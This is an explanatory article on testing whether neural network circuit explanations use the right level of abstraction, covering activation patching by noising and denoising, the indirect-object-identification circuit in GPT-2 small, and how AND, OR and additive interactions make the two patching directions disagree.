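# Testing whether a neural network circuit is described at the right level of abstraction: noising, denoising and intervention mismatches

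## What is a circuit explanation, and what is its level of abstraction?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its findings often take the form of circuit explanations, which list the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and describe what each part computes and how the results combine. A circuit explanation can list the wrong parts, or it can list the right parts but describe them at the wrong level of abstraction, for example by treating two separate signals as one. Researchers look for the second kind of error by overwriting values inside the network and observing how its output changes. There is no standard test for this under a single name. The methods come from activation patching (the overwriting technique itself), work on scoring circuits, and causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly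 summarises a detailed one.

### Networks, components and circuits

Most circuit work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with *key* vectors from that position and earlier ones. It then adds up *value* vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. Heads and MLPs read from a running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. The network uses the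 last position of the stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

One can draw all this as a computational graph, whose nodes are steps of the computation and whose edges are the routes by which one step feeds another. A component is any part of the graph whose output a researcher can overwrite separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It notes that this definition is coarser than the one Olah and colleagues introduced in 2020, in which the nodes were features (meaningful directions in the space of activations) rather than whole heads. The term is still used loosely. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for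 interpretability methods, notes that a circuit can consist of entire layers, submodules, or neurons within a submodule, and that one can count either nodes or edges.

A neural network can also be explained in formats other than a circuit. In 1992, Giles and colleagues sorted the hidden states of a recurrent network into a finite set and described the network as a finite-state automaton. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers this case before turning to circuits.

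### The running example: indirect object identification

The circuit of Wang and colleagues is for a task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and it occurs twice, at positions that the literature labels S1 and S2. A simple procedure solves the task:

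1. Find the names that have appeared in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that has appeared twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues looked for this procedure inside GPT-2 small. They first found the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back toward the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Because each head matters only at certain token positions, the circuit covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

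| Class | Heads | Role in the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to reach the same result as the Duplicate Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final token, read from the second "John" and steer the Name Movers' queries away from "John" |
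| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular Name Movers are out of action |

(Three of the heads, one Duplicate Token and two Induction, have blurrier attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy".)

A later check by a different method supports the explanation's central link, between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. In *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the S-Inhibition Heads ranked first every time among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. We would expect this pattern if the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend.

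### Measuring the output

Any test on a circuit needs a number that records how strongly the network shows the behaviour. Three are common.

*Logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts. In their guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this metric most. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. This keeps partial effects visible. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as components that only recognise that a name should come next.

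*KL divergence* compares the altered network's whole output distribution with the undisturbed network's. If the undisturbed network gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered network gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions match. Any difference, in either direction, makes it positive, including many differences unrelated to the task.

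*Accuracy* is the share of prompts that the network gets right. It is easy to interpret, but a head can shift the logits considerably without changing the top token, and accuracy does not show this. Accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" on 99.3% of the prompts of Wang and colleagues. When Mueller and colleagues let the same model generate its single most likely token on their own IOI prompts, it was right 92% of the time, and in the run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) the figure was 79.7%.

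### Three choices inside an explanation

Writing a circuit explanation requires choosing which components to include, how to group them into units, and which variables those units carry.

Wang and colleagues included attention heads in their circuit explanation but left out the MLPs. GPT-2 small can no longer do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the explanation omits components that matter to the behaviour.

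Grouping neurons and matching the groups to variables are part of interpreting a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the split between circuit and interpretation by defining an explanation as a circuit, the "where", paired with a mapping, the "what". The mapping assigns a group of neurons to each variable of a proposed algorithm and gives a rule that sorts the group's activations into the variable's possible values. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly divides the field's work into finding a circuit and assigning meanings to its components.

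An explanation's level of abstraction is the combination of its units and its variables. Two explanations can have the same boundary but differ in level, as with two descriptions of the IOI circuit.

- *Coarse.* Three units stand for the three steps of the procedure: a detector (the Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads), an inhibitor (the S-Inhibition Heads) and a mover (the rest). One variable passes from unit to unit, the identity of the repeated name.
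- *Fine.* Every head at its token position is a unit of its own. The S-Inhibition Heads carry two variables: a *token signal*, which is the name "John" itself, and a *position signal*, which is where "John" first occurred.

Researchers can also choose units and variables independently. For example, they could keep the four S-Inhibition Heads together as one unit and still give that unit two variables. Researchers disagree about what the units should be in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists individual neurons, circuits of interacting components, and patterns across whole populations of units as rival objects of explanation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), another survey, criticizes how frequently studies leave the basic causal units undefined.

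### Too coarse and too fine

An explanation is under-specified if it merges or omits parts or variables that the behaviour depends on. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the coarse description of the IOI circuit is under-specified at the S-Inhibition Heads. They took the outputs of the four heads on altered prompts and inserted them into runs on the original prompts. Some alterations changed the names but kept their positions. Others changed where the repeated name first appeared, so that "Mary and John" became "John and Mary" while "John" remained the repeated name. The mean logit differences were as follows.

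| | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token signal unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes "John" the more likely output. If the heads carried only the identity of the repeated name, the top right cell would still read 3.55. A position-only account also fails, though less badly, since unrelated names lower the value by about 1.1 even when the positions stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal fits the six cells with a mean error of 7% of the baseline, where position is 1 or −1 and token is 1, 0 or −1. The explanation therefore needs both variables, and position has more than twice the weight.

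An explanation is over-specified where it distinguishes between parts or steps in ways that make no difference to the network's behaviour. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads carry a name and a position, and someone might assign the same two variables to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that feed them. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the earlier heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. When the prompts had a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did under the same treatment of the S-Inhibition Heads. When the prompts had a different name in the same place, it fell by less than 8% of that amount. The name variable therefore has little or no effect at this stage of the circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the 8% as no change, which is a judgement.

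Absolute position can be too fine a variable. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from prompts with a longer opening, which shifts both occurrences of "John" by the same amount. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so an explanation in which the heads carry the absolute position of "John" would draw a distinction that has almost no effect here. Wang and colleagues expect that the signal is mostly about the position of one "John" relative to the other, but they do not claim to have established this.

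Together, these results show that the level of abstraction can differ between parts of the same explanation. An explanation can be too coarse at one stage and too fine at the next, and adding variables to fix the coarseness can make it too fine elsewhere.

### Noising and denoising

The experiments above use activation patching, in which a researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt and writes them into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. For a chosen set of components S, the procedure is as follows.

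1. Choose a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which resembles it closely but does not.
2. Run the network on each prompt. Save the activations of S both times, and record the output metric m.
3. *Noising.* Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the outputs of S with the activations from the corrupted run. Let every later component recompute from the altered values. Record m, and see how much of the behaviour has broken.
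4. *Denoising.* Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the outputs of S with the activations from the clean run. Again let later components recompute. Record m, and see how much of the behaviour has come back.

Noising tests whether the clean activations of S are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

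Both results depend on the corrupted prompt, because patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John" and the corrupted logit difference is normally negative. If it becomes "Alice", no name repeats, so neither "Mary" nor "John" is the right answer. If all the names change but the pattern stays the same, a head that carries only position will show no effect, even if it is important.

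To put the two directions on one scale, divide each effect by the whole distance between the clean and the corrupted run. The share of that distance which noising removes is the disruption score:

D(S) = [m(clean) − m(clean run with S corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

The share which denoising restores is the recovery score:

R(S) = [m(corrupted run with S clean) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

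These names are just for convenience. R is the normalised logit difference that Zhang and Nanda (2023) use throughout *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a quantity closely related to D, the "fractional logit difference decrease".

In an invented example, the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 3.0 and the corrupted prompt gives −1.0, so the full distance is 4.0. Noising S brings the clean run down to −0.2, so D is (3.0 + 0.2)/4.0 = 0.8. Denoising S brings the corrupted run up to 0.2, so R is (0.2 + 1.0)/4.0 = 0.3. The noising-denoising gap, D minus R, is 0.5. Corrupting S removes 80% of the behaviour, but supplying a clean S to an otherwise corrupted run recovers only 30% of it.

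The scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. For example, noising a Negative Name Mover can raise the logit difference above its clean value, which makes D negative. The metric m can also be the KL divergence from the clean run. Its clean value is zero, so D is the divergence after noising divided by the divergence of the corrupted run, and it cannot be negative.

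A patch that breaks the network can still get a middling score. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 3 and −3, a patch that leaves all logits equal gives a difference of 0, and both formulas return 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately for this reason.

### Faithfulness and completeness

D and R apply to any set of components, but for a whole circuit researchers more often report two other measures. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The IOI circuit then gave a logit difference 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Mueller and colleagues prefer a ratio, [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(network) − m(empty)],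 where "empty" is the network with all its components ablated.

A score of 1 on that ratio means the circuit matches the network, and a higher score is not always better. Some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full network. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the aim was to find what helps the behaviour or to describe what the network does. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature used one word for both aims, and they split the metric in two. The score also depends on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an IOI circuit that an automatic method had found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones. A circuit that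 scores so poorly on the type of sentence it was found on is weak evidence about good circuits, but the drop shows how much the prompts matter.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour, so that removing the circuit removes the behaviour. Wang and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires the circuit alone and the full network to perform similarly after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The IOI circuit met this criterion for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the circuit and the network differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Mueller and colleagues doubt that anyone can compute completeness tractably without already knowing the true circuit. They also distrust the usual shortcut of checking that the network fails without the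 circuit, because removing only part of a circuit can be enough to make it fail.

Faithfulness and completeness take only a set of components as input, so they give identical scores to the one-variable and two-variable accounts of the S-Inhibition Heads, which name the same heads. Both measures test the circuit's boundary but not the variables assigned to its components.

### Two comparisons

To test the level, researchers can draw on two different comparisons, which are easy to confuse because both start from the same patched runs.

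One test compares noising with denoising by checking whether D and R agree for a single group of components. This requires a choice of units but no assumption about what they compute. A gap between the scores gives information about how the units combine, because the scores differ when units are jointly required or can substitute for one another.

The other compares the network with the explanation. The researcher uses the explanation to predict what an intervention will do, performs the intervention on the network, and looks for a prediction mismatch. The −0.99 in the table above is such a mismatch, because a single-variable account of the S-Inhibition Heads implies 3.55. This comparison requires the variables, because without them there is no prediction to check.

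A gap between D and R is therefore a mismatch only if the explanation implies other values. If the network produces D = 0.8 and R = 0.3 for some group of heads, an explanation that implies those values passes the test, and one that implies equal scores fails.

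## Why do noising and denoising give different answers?

Noising and denoising test the same components in different surroundings. A noised head runs alongside clean components, while a denoised head runs alongside corrupted ones. The two scores differ if the head's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

### AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components in a larger network. A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. In the AND version, C produces the behaviour only when both A and B are clean, while in the OR version it needs only one clean input.

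| Patched component | AND: noising | AND: denoising | OR: noising | OR: denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| B | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| C | Breaks | Restores | Breaks | Restores |

Denoising only A has no effect in the AND circuit because B is still corrupted, and noising only A has no effect in the OR circuit because B is still clean. A researcher who patches one component at a time therefore needs noising to find every component of an AND circuit and denoising to find every component of an OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel as backups.

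They also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, reads the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding (the initial vector) of either word breaks the behaviour. Denoising a single component restores the behaviour only if that component is the neuron.

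The difference comes from the neuron's place in the circuit. In the clean run, L1N42 combines "Nobel" with "Peace", and its saved activation contains the result. Writing that activation into the corrupted run brings back "Prize" even though everything before the neuron is still corrupted. Denoising the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

The same circuit shows why denoising can succeed without patching the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching, which changes what one component receives from another without changing what the rest of the network receives. They need to denoise only two paths, from "Nobel" into L0H0 and from "Peace" into L1N42. L0H0 recomputes its output from the clean word and passes it to L1N42, so the link between them needs no patch.

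Noising everything outside the circuit is more demanding, because the researcher has to list every path that should stay clean. These are the two paths above and the path from the first layer to L1N42. If the list omits that third path, the patch overwrites it with a corrupted value, even if the head's output is clean. By contrast, denoising needs only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of paths or components that everything relevant must pass through. The full residual stream after any layer is a cross-section of every circuit. Denoising it at all positions restores the behaviour completely, so the result gives no information about the parts of the circuit before that layer.

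Changing the corrupted prompt can remove the gap between noising and denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest adding prompts of the form "X Peace", where only "Nobel" changes. The "Peace" embedding is then the same in both runs, so denoising the head alone restores "Prize". This makes D and R both 1 for the head, although the network is the same.

### What the gap equals

The size of the gap follows from the definitions of D and R. Take two units, a and b, which together carry the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs to the rest of the network. Write 1 for a clean unit and 0 for a corrupted one. Let f(a,b) be the output metric, rescaled so that f(1,1) = 1 and f(0,0) = 0. Then:

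D(a) = 1 − f(0,1)

R(a) = f(1,0)

D(a) − R(a) = 1 − f(0,1) − f(1,0)

D(a) is the effect of a when b is clean, and R(a) is the effect of a when b is corrupted. Statisticians call the difference between these effects the interaction between a and b.

| Structure | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | D(a) | R(a) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum, with share w from a | w | 1 − w | w | w | 0 |

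Real components usually fall between these cases. We can write any f of this kind as pa + qb + rab, where p + q + r = 1. Here p is what a contributes alone, q is what b contributes alone, and r is the joint effect that appears only when both are clean. Denoising gives R(a) = p and noising gives D(a) = p + r, so only noising includes the joint effect r in a's score.

In the earlier example with D = 0.8 and R = 0.3, let a be S and b be everything outside S. Then S alone produces 30% of the behaviour, the rest of the network alone produces 20%, and the remaining 50% requires both.

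The formula is symmetric in a and b, so the two units should have the same gap. If a researcher measures different gaps, either a third unit matters or one of the two changes the other.

With more units, f has one term for each unit and one for each group of units. D(a) is the sum of all the terms that involve a, and R(a) is the term for a alone, so the gap is the sum of the joint terms that involve a. Terms of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose half of a behaviour needs both a and b, and the other half needs either a or c. Noising a removes only the first half, because c still supplies the second. Denoising a restores only the second half, because b is still corrupted. Both scores are 0.5 and the gap is zero, although a interacts with b and c. In this case, the interactions show up in the gaps for b and c, which are +0.5 and −0.5.

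Patching one unit at a time can miss the whole structure, in both noising and denoising. If the behaviour appears whenever at least two of three units are clean, corrupting one unit breaks nothing and restoring one unit repairs nothing, so D, R and the gap are zero for all three. The scores of purely additive units must add up to 1, so the total of 0 here is a warning sign. Patching pairs of units would expose the structure, but checking every combination of n units takes 2ⁿ runs.

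### Fixed and recomputed components

The formula requires the researcher to set each unit explicitly, so that b keeps its assigned value when a changes. Heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small meet this condition automatically because they do not read each other's outputs, but heads in different layers often do not meet it automatically.

When the condition holds, noising and denoising are closely related. We divide the units into a set S and the rest, and hold every unit at its assigned value.

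1. Denoising S starts from the corrupted run and makes S clean. The result has S clean and the rest corrupted.
2. Noising the rest starts from the clean run and corrupts everything except S. The result again has S clean and the rest corrupted.

Both procedures produce the same hybrid run and the same output, so R(S) = 1 − D(rest).

Ordinary patching breaks this identity because later components recompute. In a chain where A feeds B and B feeds the output, denoising A gives B a clean input, so B recomputes and the behaviour returns, giving R(A) = 1. Noising B destroys the behaviour, so D(B) = 1 and 1 − D(B) = 0. The identity requires R(A) = 1 − D(B), but the two sides differ because B ends up clean in the first run and corrupted in the second.

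Circuit evaluations have the same problem. If the ablation in the faithfulness ratio inserts corrupted activations, the ratio for a circuit S is 1 − D(rest), with the components of S free to recompute. This ratio equals R(S) only if noising the rest does not change what S computes.

Fixing every component would restore the identity but also remove most of the interactions. If a researcher freezes the outputs of all heads and MLPs at saved values, the logit difference is close to a plain sum, apart from the normalisation step just before the logits. In the AND circuit above, a frozen C cannot respond to A or B, so the gap disappears. To measure how A and B combine, a researcher has to fix A and B but let C recompute.

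Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, calculates what freezing leaves out for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. The MLP reads a normalised version of the residual stream, which includes the head's output, so removing part of that output also changes the MLP's output. For small removals, this extra change is roughly proportional to the amount removed, with an error that grows no faster than the square of that amount if the curvature of the MLP and its normalisation step is bounded. If the researcher removes only the MLP's output, the extra change is exactly zero.

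Khemais tested the effect on five small transformers trained on an artificial recall task, with 39 selections of components to remove. The larger the discrepancy between frozen and recomputed predictions, the less often a model without interactions predicted the altered network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that had seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in 14 of the selections had nine violations when Khemais applied it to all 39. The size of the discrepancy can rank cases, but these results do not give a value below which recomputation is safe to ignore.

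### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads, such as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit, are the best-known OR-like structure in language models. They usually compensate only partially. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper, which Heimersheim and Nanda cite for its estimate that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution.

Suppose a main head supplies the whole behaviour and its backup contributes nothing while the main head is working. Let a be the main head's output, and let b be the backup's other inputs, which determine what it copies. If a is corrupted and b is clean, the backup restores 70% of the behaviour, so f(0,1) = 0.7. If a is clean and b is corrupted, the main head still supplies the whole behaviour, so f(1,0) = 1. The main head therefore has D = 0.3 and R = 1, a gap of −0.7. The backup's inputs have D = 0 and R = 0.7,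 which gives the same gap.

Here b stands for the backup's inputs, not its output. The distinction matters because the backup is inactive in the clean run, so its saved clean output contains no compensation. If a researcher freezes the backup at that output while noising the main head, D will be 1 instead of 0.3. The difference, 0.7, directly measures the self-repair.

The 70% figure is only an illustration for IOI, because Khemais describes the Hydra experiments as removing whole attention layers, while the IOI circuit has three Name Movers and eight backups that could share the work differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see, so noising would make the main head look less important than it is but wouldn't hide its effect completely.

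Work from 2026, as summarised by Khemais, supports the concern about importance scores. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues found on nine models that dormant backups distort scores obtained by removing one component at a time. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show mathematically that the effect activation patching assigns to a component includes an interaction term that depends on the state of the other components. This term grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations and disappears where the network behaves linearly. This agrees with the derivation above, in which D contains the joint terms and a sum has no gap between noising and denoising.

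### Reading gates off two circuits

Interactions also affect automatic circuit search, because most search methods use only noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that these methods systematically miss OR structures.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a 2024 workshop paper by Aaron Mueller, describes two problems with tests that change one possible cause and watch the effect. The first is preemption, where a cause produces the effect but a backup would produce it if that cause were removed. Removing the cause therefore changes nothing, and the test misses it. The second is that causal dependence is not always transitive. Noising A can change B, and noising B can change the output, even though noising A leaves the output unchanged. This matters for circuits that researchers build backwards from the output one link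 at a time, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Mueller proposes intervening on combinations of components, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, as described above.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that requires less computation. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, using edges instead of whole components, then classify every edge by comparing the two circuits.

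- An edge that only the noising circuit contains belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only the denoising circuit contains belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge in both belongs to an ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute separately.

They checked the idea on a one-layer, two-head transformer built to contain a known gate, then applied it to GPT-2 small with three search methods. ACDC removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge with all other edges intact. Edge Pruning learns a mask that switches edges on or off.

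When they use noising alone, the methods fail on OR gates in different ways. ACDC removes whichever edge of an OR gate it tests first, because the other still works. It then keeps the remaining edge, which is now essential. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one edge, and which one depends on the initial mask. EAP scores each edge while the other is intact, so it finds neither.

#### Removing one or two edges

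Chen and colleagues checked the classification on the IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component and recording the change in KL divergence. They repeated this 30 times for each receiving component. They also give an example of each gate. The values below measure how much of the effect on the output remains, so they are highest when both edges are intact. The last column shows the result of the interaction formula after each row is divided by its highest value.

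| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Other edge removed | Both removed | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.88 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.93 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The values are close to the ideal +1, −1 and 0, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the sorting already relied on what happens when one edge is clean or corrupted. The removal test mostly repeats that measurement with fewer edges changing at once. The test does show that labels from a search over thousands of edges can still be correct when a researcher examines an individual gate.

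The gates formed a plausible pattern when compared with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the IOI heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as S-Inhibition and Induction Heads feeding a Name Mover. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several Induction Heads feeding an S-Inhibition Head. ADDER gates often involved MLPs and had the largest effect on the output. One AND gate fits the original explanation poorly because its Induction Heads need input from both Previous Token and Duplicate Token Heads, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the Duplicate Token Heads as a separate route to the same result.

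#### Completeness, stability and faithfulness

The minimum circuit depends on whether the goal is faithfulness or completeness. A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate working. A complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one is enough to stop the gate. Chen and colleagues therefore combined noising and denoising. Their version of ACDC adds the two effects before applying the threshold, their version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and their version of Edge Pruning averages two masks. This at most doubles the computation needed for the search.

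They compared circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges on three tasks: IOI, completing a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15…"), and choosing a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They measured completeness by removing the circuit from the network, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit. The smallest and largest IOI circuits gave the following accuracies.

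| Search method | Edges | Noising only | Denoising only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The combined circuits did more damage than the noising circuits in every row, and the difference was largest for EAP, the method that finds no OR edges by noising. Denoising alone gave most of the improvement. The KL divergence showed a similar but less clear pattern. For ACDC at 100 edges, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.64, well within the reported spread of 0.1.

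The combined search was also more stable. For each setting, Chen and colleagues ran the search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. On IOI with 5,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits differed by 127 more edges than pairs of combined circuits for ACDC, 14.5 more for EAP and 509.5 more for Edge Pruning. Combined circuits differed less for all tasks and sizes. The gap grew with circuit size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the larger number of OR gates, but much of that growth is proportional to size. For Edge Pruning on IOI, the gap was 8.4 edges out of 100 (about 8%) and 509.5 out of 5,000 (about 10%).

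Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits, and denoising circuits were less faithful, as one would expect if they lack AND edges. EAP was again an exception, since its noising circuits were clearly less faithful than its combined ones. Combining noising and denoising improved completeness and stability instead. In a preprint version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better.

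Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classification cannot identify an XOR gate, which is active when exactly one input is active. Corrupting both inputs of such a gate leaves its output unchanged, so there is no difference between the clean and corrupted outputs from which to calculate D and R. The two-out-of-three structure described earlier is also a problem, because neither noising nor denoising finds its edges when they are tested one at a time.

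*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses the classification to study how circuits for different tasks conflict during fine-tuning. It applies the classification to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, two language models far larger than GPT-2 small, and turns the gates into logical clauses so that two tasks do not count as conflicting just because they share a redundant edge.

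### Do equal edge counts align the two circuits?

Sorting edges by comparing two circuits only works if the circuits are similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit omits, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND edges. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the comparison will mislabel ADDER edges as OR edges. Chen and colleagues call this a problem of "granularity", but they mean the number of edges, not the level of abstraction.

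Two misalignment scores measure the problem, and higher values mean more mislabelled ADDER edges. Once one edge of an AND gate is missing, removing a second should change little, so the AND score takes the average change from removing that second edge and subtracts the same average for a randomly thinned AND set. The OR score compares the outputs of the full OR set and a thinned one, first with one edge removed from each and then with two. It subtracts the second result from the first and adds 1.5 to keep the score positive.

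Chen and colleagues fixed an IOI noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller, the OR score was high when it was much larger, and both were acceptable when the sizes were about equal. Across the three tasks and three search methods, the ratio that minimised the sum of the scores ranged from 1.03:1 to 1.12:1. They describe this ratio as noising to denoising edges in one place and as AND to OR edges in another. They rounded it to 1:1 and used equal sizes in all their experiments.

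If the noising and denoising circuits are the same size, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges, whatever the network is like. The paper does not discuss this consequence of its choice. The AND count is the size of the noising circuit minus the number of shared edges, and the OR count is the size of the denoising circuit minus the same number. For example, a network with 60 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 40 ADDER edges should have a noising circuit of 100 edges and a denoising circuit of 60. Forcing both to 100 means adding 40 edges to the denoising circuit, and any of those that are not in the noising circuit will be counted as OR edges.

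The reported proportions should therefore be interpreted with care. Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges with ACDC, which they attribute to how ACDC searches. But if the noising and denoising circuits were the same size, the AND and OR counts would match however ACDC searched. With EAP, they report significantly fewer OR edges, and they say AND edges are similarly rare only for Edge Pruning. If EAP found more AND than OR edges, its noising and denoising circuits must have differed in size.

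In these experiments, the misalignment scores support keeping the two circuits roughly equal in size to limit mislabelling, but they do not justify using the resulting counts to estimate how common AND and OR gates are. To estimate that, a researcher could apply the same threshold to both D and R for every edge and let the circuits differ in size.

### Patching compared with removal

Disagreement between interventions does not always mean that components interact. Khemais proves this for an idealised network in which components only add to the output. Call the input that supplies an activation the donor, and the input whose run receives it the receiver. Component i has strength αᵢ on a given input, and βᵢ is the effect of one unit of that strength on the output. Patching and removal change the receiver's output by different amounts:

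Patching: βᵢ × (αᵢ on the donor − αᵢ on the receiver)

Removal: −βᵢ × (αᵢ on the receiver)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its activation on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small, so patching in a component can change the receiver's answer even if the component wasn't necessary for the original answer.

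Khemais gives an example with two components. Each has β = 1, a strength of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. The sign of the output determines the answer, and the receiver's output is −1. Patching in the donor's value for either component adds 1.5, which makes the output positive and changes the answer. Removing either component adds only 0.5, so the output stays negative and the answer doesn't change.

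A similar disagreement appeared in one of the small trained transformers. Patching the output of the first MLP recovered slightly more than the full difference between the two inputs (a median of 1.043 over 20 pairs) and changed the top answer in 85% of cases. Removing the relevant directions from the same MLP's weights still left 57% of the receiver's answers correct.

Removal here means editing the weights so that the component no longer writes in certain directions, whereas noising inserts a value from another input. Khemais shows that the weight edit is equivalent to making the same change to the component's activation, and the two methods agreed to within eight millionths of a logit. So the disagreement with patching comes from the replacement value.

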